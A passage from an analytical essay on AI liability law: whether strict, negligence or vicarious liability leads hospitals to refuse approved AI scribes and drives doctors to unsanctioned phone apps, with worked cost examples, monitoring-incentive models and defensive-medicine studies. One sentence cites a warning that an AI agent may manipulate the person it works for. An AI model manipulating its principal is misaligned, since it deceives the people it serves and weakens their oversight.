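The sums above leave out the mistakes that doctors make when they type their own notes. This omission matters because liability can encourage a new technology as well as discourage it. In Galasso and Luo's model, the effort a firm puts into developing a new technology equals

(*b*ₙ − *b*ₒ) + (*r*ₒ − *r*ₙ) × *L*

where *b*ₙ and *b*ₒ are the profits from the new and old technologies before any liability, *r*ₙ and *r*ₒ are their chances of injuring someone, and *L* is the expected liability cost of an injury. Raising *L* reduces the effort if the new technology is riskier than the old one, and increases it if the new one is safer.

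The evidence Galasso and Luo review fits this fairly well. When American states capped damages for non-economic harm in malpractice cases, patents on medical devices fell by 15% on average, probably because doctors needed devices that help them avoid accidents less. A 1993 study of large manufacturers by Viscusi and Moore found that research spending rose with the cost of liability insurance at low and moderate levels, and fell only when the cost was very high. Galasso and Luo conclude that the simple view that liability discourages innovation is wrong. Critics who cite the implant case should therefore cite these results too.

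However, strict liability encourages employers to switch to a safer method only if the same rule covers both the old method and the new one. Suppose that doctors' typed notes do £160,000 of harm a year, a fifth of it through carelessness. Under negligence, the hospital pays only for that fifth, or £32,000. The AI scribe would cut the harm to £100,000, but if strict liability applies only to AI, the hospital would pay for all of it. Harm to patients would fall by £60,000, while the hospital would pay £68,000 more, ignoring legal fees. A hospital that saved more than £68,000 by using the scribe would still gain from switching, but one that saved £50,000 would keep the more dangerous typed notes.

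This is probably the best argument for the critics' second step, because it doesn't depend on awards being inflated or officers being timid. Lyons's complaint about laws that single out AI is also strongest here. But this is an argument against unequal rules, and a legislature could remove the bias by applying strict liability to errors in typed notes as well.

### Negligence can also make employers too cautious

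Negligence did well in the table partly because the hospital knew what counted as reasonable care, which may be hard to know with AI. *How Should AI Liability Work* says that lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases against software developers because the standard of care is hard to define. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without much technical expertise could make decisions that shape AI in unintended ways.

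Shavell explains that if courts may misjudge a firm's care, a sensible firm tends to take more precautions than the risk justifies, because the extra ones protect it from being wrongly found careless. Suppose the hospital expects courts to blame its carelessness for 70% of the scribe's harm. With the same mark-up for fees and awards, its bill is £105,000. It could pay £80,000 a year for a second person to read every note. This would reduce the harm from £100,000 to £80,000 and, by making the hospital look so careful, reduce the share that courts blame on its carelessness to 10%. The bill would fall to £12,000, so the hospital would save £13,000 overall by hiring the second reader, even though it would spend £80,000 to prevent only £20,000 of harm.

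But the hospital still uses the scribe. An unclear negligence standard mostly leads employers to waste effort on precautions, and they refuse the tool only when those precautions, or the remaining liability, become too expensive. Under strict liability the hospital would have no reason to hire the second reader, because looking careful would not affect whether it had to pay. A critic who wants to replace strict liability with negligence therefore has to explain how courts will make the standard clear enough for employers to rely on.

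### Care and the amount of activity

Strict liability and negligence can both lead people to take the right amount of care, but critics are right that strict liability also reduces how much of an activity they do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the standard account. Under negligence, careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents that happen in spite of their care, so they ignore those accidents when they decide how far to drive, even though each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability they pay for every accident, so they have reason both to drive carefully and to drive only when the trip is worth the risk.

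For the scribe, let *z* be the number of consultations that use it and *b*(*z*) the total benefit. Let *c* be what it costs to check each note to the best standard, meaning the one that minimises the cost of checking plus the expected harm. Let *r* be the expected harm that remains in each consultation after the check. The best amount of use is the point where one more consultation adds a benefit just equal to its full cost:

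*b*′(*z*) = *c* + *r*

A hospital under strict liability pays both *c* and *r*, so it stops when *b*′(*z*) = *c* + *r*. But a careful hospital under negligence pays only *c*, so it continues until *b*′(*z*) = *c*, which is too much use. If checking a note costs £1 and leaves £2 of expected harm, a scribe that saves £1.50 of a doctor's time in a routine blood pressure review isn't worth using, but a careful hospital under negligence would use it because it pays only the £1.

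So a fall in AI use after a move to strict liability doesn't by itself show that the law has backfired, because the rule is meant to cause some of that fall. The difference between the two rules is also small if *r* is small, as it would be for a scribe that rarely does harm once a doctor has checked the note. Ramakrishnan adds that economists draw the line between the rules too sharply, because courts can find it negligent to carry on an activity at all if the risk is unreasonable.

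Shavell's result assumes that the hospital receives all the benefit, pays damages exactly equal to the harm and has no legal costs. Over-avoidance appears when these assumptions fail. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) supports strict liability for developers of the most advanced AI but would cap it. Trout expects that a cap far above about $200 billion would reduce activity without making developers more careful, and cites AI's wider benefits as a reason to keep insurance affordable.

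Another assumption in the model is that a driver who stays at home harms nobody. But a doctor who loses the approved scribe could still harm patients by using an unapproved one on a phone.

### The employee's decision

An employee who is considering an unsanctioned tool compares the time it saves with the chance and cost of being caught. Let *t* be the weekly value of the time saved, over and above what the best sanctioned tool would save. Let *q* be the chance of being caught in a given week, and *k* the cost of being caught. A purely self-interested employee uses the tool when

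*t* > *q* × *k*

Suppose a scribe app saves a doctor three hours a week, which the doctor values at £30 an hour, or £90 a week. The hospital bans the app and has a 0.2% chance each week of noticing it, and the doctor would pay £10,000 to avoid the disciplinary process that would follow. The expected penalty is £20 a week, so the doctor uses the app. To deter this doctor, the weekly chance would have to exceed 0.9%, or about one in three over a working year of 46 weeks.

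If the hospital had supplied an approved scribe that saves two and a half hours, the app would save only another half an hour, worth £15, and the same £20 penalty would deter the doctor. Not supplying the approved scribe raises the reward for breaking the rules from £15 to £90, a much bigger change than most bans make to the penalty. This supports DNV's advice that employers make the sanctioned service easier to get than the unsanctioned one. It also suggests that an employer could safely ban consumer chatbots if it provided a good alternative.

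People are less calculating than this, and many employees obey rules they dislike. DNV describes employees who mean no harm but have to choose between a security policy and a tight deadline, and expects many of them to choose the deadline. The answer should also vary by occupation. A doctor who believed being caught would end a career worth £500,000 would face an expected penalty of £1,000 a week and would not use the app.

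A ban changes the hospital's legal position much more than it changes the doctor's calculation. Once the hospital withdraws the scribe, it no longer supplies any AI for which it could be strictly liable, and it has some evidence that it took precautions. It remains vicariously liable for careless doctors, but that may cost it far less than the strict liability it has escaped. Harm to patients barely affected the doctor's calculation even before the ban, because the hospital usually pays for an employee's mistakes and few employees could afford a large award anyway. The ban increases *k*, but it doesn't change *q* unless the hospital also looks for violations, and there are no company logs to check when staff use personal devices and accounts.

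Shavell recommends vicarious liability where employees can't pay for the harm they do, because it gives the employer a reason to control them. The main question for the opposing side is whether this liability leads to better supervision of AI.

### What the position predicts

If strict liability does backfire in this way, it should leave traces that researchers could look for:

- When the law makes organisations that use AI more liable, their approved use should fall compared with similar organisations elsewhere. It should fall most where outsiders get the benefits or insurers refuse cover, and hardly at all for very profitable uses.
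- Employers should give up some uses that are safer than the work they replace. If they give up only uses that do more harm than good, the law is working as Shavell describes.
- Capping damages, or making insurance cheaper, should bring some of the lost use back.
- After their employer withdraws or refuses a tool, the same staff should use more unsanctioned AI than before. The increase should be largest where a phone is enough and detection is unlikely, and small where the employer offers a good substitute.
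- Each unsanctioned use should be harmful enough to outweigh the sanctioned use that the refusal prevented.

The critics' argument would be much weaker if staff used unsanctioned tools just as much in organisations that face little liability, or kept using them after their employer supplied an equally good approved tool.

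## The case that liability makes employers supervise AI better

The backfire argument's own premise counts against it. If doctors who are refused an AI scribe use phone apps instead, and the hospital has to pay when an app harms a patient, then refusing is expensive. A hospital that foresees this should supply a scribe.

In the last section, a hospital refused the scribe because it expected £140,000 of benefit and a bill of £150,000, so refusing seemed to save £10,000. But the hospital left out what it would pay after refusing. In the earlier example where a fifth of the consultations moved to personal phones, using the phones caused £60,000 of harm a year, and the hospital was vicariously liable for half of it. With the same 50% added for legal fees and generous awards, it would pay £45,000, so refusing would cost it £35,000 more than approving. If the hospital were strictly liable for any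 AI its staff used at work, it would pay £90,000 after a refusal.

Even a low displacement share can change the decision. If only 5% of the consultations moved to phones, the hospital would pay £11,250 under vicarious liability, slightly more than the £10,000 it hoped to save. These sums assume that doctors who get the approved scribe stop using their own. As long as the employer is liable for the harm its staff cause, it has more reason not to refuse a tool when more of them would evade the refusal.

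A ban alone reduces the hospital's bill only to the extent that staff obey it. The hospital would do better to find out which apps doctors use and why, then supply something safer that does the same job. Training also helps. If spending £5,000 on it halved the harm from carelessness, the hospital would save £22,500. But a hospital would struggle to train staff to use an app it has banned, which is another reason to approve one.

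This argument depends on harm coming to light. If patients could prove only a fifth of the harm phone apps caused, the £45,000 would fall to £9,000, and refusing would save the hospital money again. An approved scribe can keep records that a patient's lawyer may ask for, while an app on a doctor's phone may leave the hospital with none.

### Who favours strict or vicarious liability, and why

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, argue that the law needs to hold firms liable for their employees because many employees cannot pay and because an employer may be able to catch and punish wrongdoers more cheaply than the state. The second reason applies well to unsanctioned AI use, since a hospital is much better placed than a regulator to learn that its doctors dictate notes into their phones.

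Under ordinary vicarious liability, however, a hospital may owe nothing for a doctor's conduct if the doctor checks an app's note carefully and still misses a subtle error. Arlen and Kraakman report that Polinsky and Shavell have proposed closing this gap by making firms strictly liable even when the employee took care. This rule would give an employer the strongest reason to replace a bad unsanctioned tool with a good approved one.

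Other writers want to extend vicarious liability to AI itself. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) draws an analogy with *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the traditional name for employers' vicarious liability. Trout also cites Lior's argument that strict liability is fair when one side creates far more risk than the other. A patient poses no risk to the hospital comparable to the risk a bad note poses to the patient. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) adds that AI has not displaced traditional tort rules, including *respondeat superior*, so courts could use them without a special AI statute.

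In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis argues that a company should answer for an algorithm as if it were a human employee when the company has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. A hospital's approved AI scribe would probably pass this test. A doctor's phone app might benefit the hospital just as much, but the hospital doesn't control it. Used alone, the test would therefore reward employers for avoiding control over AI, although ordinary vicarious liability for the doctor would offset some of that reward. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) sets demanding criteria for any such rule and finds that most of the available models fail them.

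Strict liability also spares victims from proving what went wrong inside an organisation. In an argument Ramakrishnan discusses, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil says that someone injured by a chatbot's bad advice would otherwise have to show that the developer tested it too little and that more testing would have prevented the injury. This may be very hard when nobody can trace the error through the model. A patient suing a hospital over its supervision of AI would face a similar problem. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the carelessness is clear. For instance, they do so when a company fails to warn of a danger, because few victims can prove they would have heeded the warning.

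An employer can also be liable for its own poor supervision. American agency law can hold a principal liable for negligence "in selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, and notes that agency law limits liability to foreseeable harm. Few employers could now claim that the use of unsanctioned tools was unforeseeable.

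Such a rule still can't make people supervise what they have no practical way to supervise. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) warns that human oversight is expensive and that an AI agent may manipulate the person it works for. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that making the human behind an agent pay for harm deters nothing if nobody could practicably have prevented it. A hospital can usually do something to prevent harm, because even if it can't see its doctors' phones, it can give doctors less reason to use them.

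### Preventing harm and discovering it

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish two ways a firm can reduce misconduct. Preventive measures make misconduct harder or less rewarding, without changing the chance that the authorities discover it. Policing measures make discovery more likely. Supplying a good AI scribe is mainly preventive, because a doctor who has one gains little from an unsanctioned phone app. Logging AI use, auditing the logs and reporting incidents are policing measures.

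The strongest argument for strict liability is that it helps prevent harm. A hospital that has to pay for all the harm its AI causes can compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it avoids, using knowledge of its own wards that no court has. Under negligence, a judge might have to decide whether the hospital should have bought a better AI scribe or trained its doctors for two hours instead of one.

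Strict liability also covers decisions that no court would call careless. Arlen and Kraakman cite pay and promotion policies that reward short-run profits and so encourage employees to break rules. Similarly, a hospital that judges doctors by how many patients they see encourages them to use whatever app saves time. If the hospital has to pay for the resulting errors, it has a reason to reconsider how it judges doctors.

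Arlen (1994), however, argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that strict liability can discourage firms from looking for wrongdoing, because the authorities can use what a firm finds against it.

### Why a liable employer might not keep logs

Logging AI use changes what an employer expects to pay in two opposite ways. Staff who know about the logs take fewer risks, so there are fewer incidents. But the logs also make each remaining incident more likely to be discovered. Arlen and Kraakman call the first the deterrent effect and the second the liability enhancement effect.

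In their own example, a firm that doesn't monitor has five wrongs, each with a one-in-five chance of detection. Monitoring reduces these to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two. The same numbers can describe a hospital whose doctors use unsanctioned AI. Say that each incident does a patient £100,000 of harm, that the hospital pays this amount whenever an incident comes to light, and that logging visits to AI services on its network and devices costs £20,000 a year. The hospital expects to pay:

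- without logs: 5 × 1/5 × £100,000 = £100,000
- with logs: 3 × 1/2 × £100,000 + £20,000 = £170,000

The hospital saves £40,000 through deterrence, because it avoids two incidents that each had a one-in-five chance of costing it £100,000. It loses £90,000 through liability enhancement, because each of the other three incidents is now 30 percentage points more likely to lead to a payment. After paying for the system, the hospital is £70,000 worse off, even though the logs prevent £200,000 of harm to its patients.

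Higher damages would make this worse. At £1 million per incident, the hospital would expect to pay £1 million without logs and £1.52 million with them. This is a serious problem for the argument that heavier liability alone will make employers supervise AI more closely.

A firm's own records can be used against it, as has happened in other industries. Arlen and Kraakman cite the investment firm Princeton Newport, whose trading records and taped telephone calls gave the American government evidence against it. Community Bank disclosed its employee's upload within days of noticing it. A bank that never noticed such an upload would have nothing to disclose.

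Logs also deter staff only if they expect someone to read them. Suppose the hospital announces that it will review the logs, its doctors believe it, and incidents fall to three. If the hospital then secretly skips the review, each incident still has only a one-in-five chance of being discovered, so the hospital pays £60,000 instead of £170,000. Doctors who suspect this will carry on as before. Arlen and Kraakman call this a credibility problem and illustrate it with brokers who can't tell whether their firm tapes their calls.

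A strictly liable employer may still keep logs. In the example, the hospital would keep them if they reduced incidents to one a year, because its total cost would fall to £70,000. Early discovery can also prevent harm. Suppose that in half of the three cases a year, someone reviewing the logs asks the doctor to recheck the notes, and they find the missing allergy before anyone prescribes penicillin. Only 1.5 incidents a year then harm a patient, the hospital's cost falls to £95,000, and logging narrowly pays for itself. This chance to prevent harm is an important difference between clinical errors and the deliberate crimes that Arlen and Kraakman mainly discuss. Early discovery helps less with data leaks, which are hard to reverse once the file has left the organisation.

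Ramakrishnan finds a similar problem among AI developers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of how people use it. If it instead publishes the model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack will struggle to prove that the attacker used that model. Liability can therefore favour the riskier release. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes this worse, because under negligence the developer at least has to worry about looking careless. An employer faces much the same choice between an approved scribe that keeps logs and phone apps whose use it never sees.

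A negligence rule doesn't remove the problem, though. A hospital that finds widespread misuse and does little about it has created evidence of its own carelessness. Ramakrishnan notes that in America, proof that a company knew of a risk can also lead to punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

### Rules that would reward employers for looking

Legal writers have proposed several rules that might solve or avoid this problem. The table applies them to the same hospital, with the same number of incidents under each rule, and leaves out the cost of buying an approved tool.

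| Rule | Cost without logs | Cost with logs | Does the hospital gain by keeping logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | £100,000 | £170,000 | No |
| High penalty, reduced for firms that monitor and report | £500,000 | £320,000 | Yes |
| Compensation, plus £100,000 per incident if the employer didn't look | £200,000 | £170,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, but nobody can use the logs against the employer | £100,000 | £80,000 | Yes |
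| Full defence for an employer that supplied a vetted tool | £0 | £20,000 | No |
| Full exemption for certified employers, if certification requires logs | £100,000 | £20,000 | Yes |
| Only the developer is liable | £0 | £20,000 | No |

#### Lower liability for firms that monitor and report

Arlen and Kraakman favour what they call a composite regime, which "imposes high penalties subject to mitigation for firms that engage in compliance activities". They set each penalty at the harm divided by the chance of detection. Suppose an incident does £100,000 of harm, and the chance of detecting it is one in five at a hospital that keeps no logs and one in two at a hospital that monitors properly. If the incident came to light, the first hospital would pay £500,000 and the second £200,000. Averaged over all incidents, including those nobody discovers, a hospital pays exactly the harm done, so it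 gains from logging and from preventing each further incident.

The penalty must also make it worthwhile for the hospital to report incidents it finds in its logs. The hospital can report an incident and pay £200,000, or keep quiet. If there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone else will find out, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed £1 million. A small clinic might be unable to pay that. Such sums also don't fit ordinary compensation, since a patient with £100,000 of harm would receive several times that amount. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that lawmakers could combine civil liability with a criminal penalty for firms that neglect their duties.

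The main objection is that courts must decide how much monitoring is enough. Arlen and Kraakman accept that firms will monitor too little if courts set the standard too low, and too much if they set it too high. They also point out that courts can assess equipment more easily than human effort. A judge can easily confirm that a hospital kept logs, but may struggle to tell whether anyone read them properly.

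American experience gives some reason to worry. In 1991, federal sentencing guidelines began reducing penalties for companies with compliance programmes. *Organizational Misconduct* describes a wider shift since then from strict vicarious liability to liability that depends on the organisation's own care. Courts and agencies typically ask whether a company had internal structures "ostensibly designed to detect and discourage" misconduct. A hospital could satisfy such a test with a written policy, an annual online course and logs that nobody reads.

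Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider a simpler rule for AI developers, under which a developer that "did not take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident" would owe damages beyond compensation. If the same rule applied to the hospital, logging would be worthwhile once those extra damages exceeded £70,000 an incident. But Ramakrishnan doubts that such rules can fully counteract the incentive to stay ignorant, particularly when the harm could bankrupt the developer, and wants regulation that requires developers to investigate risks in advance. The bankruptcy problem is less serious for a hospital whose scribe occasionally leaves something out of a note. The EU AI Act's coming duty to keep logs is also direct regulation, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

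The law could also let employers keep logs that nobody can use against them. In the example, this would keep the hospital's chance of paying for an incident at one in five, so it would get the deterrence without the extra liability. But Arlen and Kraakman think it "strains credulity" that firms would investigate and report their own misconduct, trusting the authorities to ignore what they had learned. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had a related privilege for companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman criticise this kind of rule because it also keeps the evidence out of cases against the employees responsible. With AI, such a rule could stop a patient from using the log that shows which app produced the faulty note.

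#### A defence for employers that supplied a vetted tool

Saxena (2026), in *Shadow AI Governance*, describes a rule under which an employer is liable for unsanctioned use "unless the employer has provided lawful, secure alternatives". Saxena says courts have already moved toward this rule but names no decision that applies it, so it is safer to treat the rule as a proposal.

The defence would directly encourage employers to offer AI. A hospital with no approved tool expects to pay £100,000 a year in liability, and would spend up to that amount on a tool that brought its liability to zero. But once it has the defence, it has no financial reason to care about the unsanctioned use that remains, and its logs no longer affect how much it pays.

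The biggest objection is that an employer could buy the cheapest tool that passes the legal test. If the approved scribe were slow or bad at accents, doctors would keep using their phones, and a patient harmed as a result would have no claim against the hospital. Courts could guard against this by checking how many staff use the approved tool, since that is harder to fake than a purchase order. They could also treat supplying a tool as reducing the employer's liability rather than ending it, so that the employer still has some incentive to watch for staff using other tools.

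#### Safe harbours tied to certification

A safe harbour protects an organisation from liability if it meets conditions set in advance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one for developers of the most advanced AI. Government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would get "protections from tort liability for customer misuse of their models".

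This wouldn't change the hospital's calculation, because Ball's protection is for developers. It could even make the hospital's position worse. If a doctor misused a certified chatbot, the patient might be unable to sue the developer and could sue only the hospital.

Saxena expects an employer's version to emerge, with "certified enterprise AI gateways attracting liability exemptions". A gateway is a controlled service through which staff reach AI models, so it can record what they send and block confidential files. In the table, the exemption covers all AI that staff use, and the hospital finds it worth paying £20,000 for logs to obtain it. But an exemption that broad would have the same weakness as the vetted-tool defence, because the hospital would no longer pay for harm from AI used on phones. If the exemption covered only use through the gateway, the hospital would still want to move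 doctors onto it, but would again have a reason not to check their phones closely.

Certifiers may attract customers by being lenient, which would make their certificates less reliable. Ball includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom". Certificates can also go out of date quickly. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, and therefore prefers oversight of whole companies to oversight of particular models. For the same reason, a hospital's safe harbour should probably depend on how it supervises AI, not just on which scribe it bought.

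#### Liability mainly on developers

Trout argues that developers of the most advanced AI should bear "limited, strict, and exclusive" liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. "Exclusive" means nobody else would be liable to the victims. A missed penicillin allergy falls far below that threshold, but some of Trout's reasons also apply to smaller harms. Trout cites research finding that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the people who use their systems. Trout also cites the legal scholar David Vladeck, who argues that developers and manufacturers are better able to absorb the cost or spread it among customers.

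If lawmakers extended exclusive liability to everyday harm, the hospital would no longer have to refuse AI for fear of lawsuits. That would remove the second step of the critics' chain, at least where liability was the cause. But the hospital would also lose its reason to train its doctors or keep logs, since it would pay nothing for their mistakes with AI.

The main objection to exclusive developer liability in ordinary workplaces is that developers have little control over how staff use their tools. The company behind a consumer chatbot may not know that a user is a doctor writing up a consultation, and it can't make the doctor read the note before signing it. According to the research Trout cites, users can help prevent harm, but their role shrinks as AI systems become more autonomous. Exclusive developer liability would therefore suit an agent that works overnight without supervision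 better than a scribe whose notes a doctor has to sign.

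## What defensive medicine shows about avoiding legal risk

The hospital in the last two sections and its costs were imaginary. Medicine is an obvious place to look for evidence of how real professionals change their work when they fear lawsuits. Economists and health researchers have studied defensive medicine, or treatment meant to avoid lawsuits, for decades.

American doctors are sued often enough to worry about it. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, report that 31% have faced a malpractice suit during their careers. States changed their malpractice laws at different times, mostly before 2005, so researchers can compare doctors whose legal risk fell with doctors whose risk stayed the same.

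Hospitals and insurers also record what treatment each patient received and whether the patient survived, so researchers can check whether patients did worse without the avoided care. That check matters for the second step of the critics' claim, because over-avoidance means giving up something worth having. Few employers keep comparable records of the AI tools they decided not to buy.

### Extra care and refused care

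Doctors who fear a lawsuit may add tests, procedures or referrals of little or no medical value, hoping to prevent a bad outcome, discourage a claim or persuade a court that the care met the legal standard. This is called assurance behaviour. They may also give up dangerous procedures, or turn away patients who have complicated problems or seem likely to sue, which is called avoidance behaviour.

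A hospital practices assurance when it pays a second person to reread every note from its AI scribe, and avoidance when it refuses to use the scribe at all. The critics' claim depends mostly on avoidance, because a hospital that buys the scribe and checks its notes too much wastes money but gives its doctors little reason to use an unapproved app on their phones.

David Studdert and colleagues asked Pennsylvania doctors about both in May 2003, when malpractice insurance was in turmoil. They chose six specialties that attract many lawsuits, including neurosurgery, obstetrics and emergency medicine, and 824 doctors (65%) replied. According to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Assurance was reported by 92%, and 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years,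 for example by giving up trauma surgery. Doctors who lacked confidence in their insurance, or found the premiums a burden, reported more defensive practice.

These figures come from doctors' own accounts, in a state where the medical profession was lobbying for limits on damages. Researchers who look at treatment records find smaller effects.

### Heart patients in states that limited damages

In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, to study elderly patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They compared how hospital spending changed in states that had passed "direct" reforms, such as caps on damages, and in states that had not. If, for example, spending per patient had risen by 20% where the law stayed the same and by 13% where a state capped damages, they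 would have attributed the seven-point difference to the cap, after allowing for other differences between the states.

They found that reforms that directly limited liability cut spending by 5% to 9%, without substantial effects on deaths or complications. Reforms that limited liability only indirectly had no substantial effect on spending. Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, adds that the treatment doctors gave under greater legal pressure cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

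The reduction was larger for patients with ischaemic heart disease than for those who had had a heart attack. Kessler suggests that the heart disease cases, which were less severe, left more room for defensive treatment because the medical need for intensive care was less clear. Legal risk may likewise affect an employer's decisions about AI tools of doubtful value much more than its decisions about tools that are clearly worth their cost.

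In later work, Kessler and McClellan estimated that reducing the burden of legal defence by a quarter would cut the intensity of heart treatment by about 6%, and that resolving claims six months sooner would cut hospital costs by 2.8%. These are projections for reforms that no state had tried, but they suggest that doctors want to avoid the lawsuit itself as well as the money they might owe if they lost.

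### Patients who cannot sue

Patients can still sue when damages are capped. The US Military Health System offers a much sharper contrast, because active-duty personnel cannot sue over care from military doctors on a base. Their dependants can sue, even over care in the same hospital, and active-duty patients can sue over care at a civilian hospital.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate the effect of removing liability. They measured the gap between military and civilian hospitals for active-duty patients, then subtracted the corresponding gap for patients who could sue in either place. This adjusts for the possibility that the two kinds of hospital treat patients differently for reasons unrelated to law. As a second test, they used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

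Both methods gave about the same result. Immunity reduced inpatient spending by roughly 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Diagnostic testing fell by 22%. The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). RevCycleIntelligence reports that the effect was stronger in states without caps on non-economic damages, which is consistent with doctors there having more to fear from lawsuits.

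This is probably the best single study of defensive medicine, though Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, so they may gain less from ordering extra tests. Active-duty patients are also healthier than average. In an interview headed *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers concluded from the 5% figure that doctors treat patients less intensively when nobody can sue, but that the effect on America's health spending is limited.

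### Births, where liability may reduce treatment

Frakes and Gruber's next study, *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (2020), applied the same approach to childbirth and also compared births to the same mother under different legal conditions. Surprisingly, doctors with immunity performed more caesareans, again with no measurable harm to patients. The study covered just over a million births, and the increase was about 4%, according to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* (2020).

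If immunity leads to more operations, liability must have been preventing some. Gruber's explanation is that doctors may treat patients less when they worry about "errors of commission", meaning harm from something they did. Patients seldom sue a surgeon for ordering an unnecessary scan, but a caesarean can injure the mother and lead to a lawsuit.

An employer deciding whether to supply an AI tool is more like a doctor deciding whether to perform a caesarean than one deciding whether to order a scan. Supplying an AI scribe can injure someone, whereas a patient would find it hard to sue a hospital for not buying one. The births study therefore supports the critics' second step more directly than the better-known findings about unnecessary tests do. But it found only a small reduction in activity, and there was no evidence that patients would have been better off with the caesareans that weren't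 performed.

Even the direction of this effect is uncertain. Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings that malpractice reforms reduced intensive procedures in childbirth, ten that reforms increased them, and thirty that showed no clear effect. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* describes research by Anupam Jena and colleagues in which obstetricians who performed relatively more caesareans were less likely to face a claim. A doctor who knew that might perform more caesareans to avoid a claim.

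### Damage caps and null results

The broadest recent review of this research, by Courtemanche and Garuccio, covers more than 100 findings. Its most useful results concern caps on non-economic damages, which limit awards for pain and suffering.

The review supports the first step in the critics' argument fairly well, at least in reverse. Among the studies that tracked changes over time, ten findings showed that these caps, or malpractice reform in general, reduced claims, insurance premiums or doctors' sense of legal risk. Three showed no clear effect and none showed an increase. For other kinds of reform, three findings showed a reduction, five showed no clear effect and two showed an increase. Changing the law can therefore alter the legal risk professionals face, but many changes that sound important have very little effect.

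Doctors' responses varied with the type of care. Diagnostic tests are the classic example of defensive medicine, yet the review finds no clear change in testing after caps. Moghtaderi and colleagues (2019), for instance, found that caps increased spending on imaging for Medicare patients but reduced stent and bypass procedures. They suggested that doctors who feel safer from lawsuits may tolerate more ambiguity, which can make treatment either cheaper or more expensive.

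Among the newer studies in the review, Panthöfer (2022) gives some of the clearest evidence of waste. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after caps, but hospital admissions for conditions that antibiotics can prevent did not rise. Mushinski and colleagues (2022) found no overall effect on caesareans, but fewer caesareans in pregnancies that were not high-risk. Ellenbogen and colleagues (2024) found no evidence of an effect on diagnostic services.

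*Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*, a separate national study, found that emergency departments admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in states and years with more malpractice claims. The extra admissions cost $330 million. The pattern fits the idea that doctors admit patients to protect themselves from lawsuits, but states with many claims may differ in other ways that affect admissions.

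A study that finds no clear effect may show that caps do nothing, or it may be too imprecise to detect a moderate change. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge this, and also that most older studies ignore a recently recognised source of bias that arises when states change their laws at different times. Simply counting findings gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps reduce defensive medicine in at least some settings, which seems a fair reading of the studies. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in lower liability, supported their review, though they say the views are their own.

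### Whether doctors stop practising

The most extreme way for a doctor to avoid legal risk is to move to another state or retire early. If liability commonly led professionals to abandon worthwhile work, the effect should be visible in the number of doctors.

The effect of malpractice liability on the supply of doctors is barely visible. A 2005 study by Kessler and colleagues found that direct malpractice reforms increased the number of doctors in a state by 3.3% after three years, according to Newswise. *Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?* (Matsa, 2007) found that caps on damages didn't change the supply of doctors for the average resident, but increased the number of specialists in the most remote rural areas by 10% to 12%. Matsa thinks rural doctors reacted more because they faced higher legal costs that insurance didn't cover, and because their patients were more likely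 to go without care if prices rose.

Researchers can compare what doctors in Pennsylvania said with what they did. Mello, Studdert and colleagues concluded in *Effects of a Malpractice Crisis on Specialist Supply and Patient Access* that liability was having "demonstrable effects" on the supply of specialists. They used the same 824 replies that Studdert and colleagues analysed. A later study followed more than 47,000 doctors through the records of the state's malpractice insurance fund. An average of 16% of high-risk specialists stopped practising in Pennsylvania each year from 1999 to 2002, after premiums had jumped. Before the crisis, the figure had been 15%, according to Claims Journal's *Study* (2007). The number of high-risk specialists per 100,000 residents rose between 1993 and 2002. The number of obstetricians fell by nearly 8%, but births also fell somewhat.

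Both sets of doctors may have given accurate answers. A surgeon who stops doing trauma operations but still does hip replacements has restricted a practice without leaving the state, so a headcount would miss the change. The state's medical society also objected that the insurance data can't show why anyone came or went. Still, the records don't support the claims of a mass exodus that were common in Pennsylvania at the time.

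### Whether the threat of lawsuits made care safer

Some argue that liability improves supervision of AI because the threat of paying for harm leads organisations to take better care. If that is right, patients should also do better where doctors face more legal risk.

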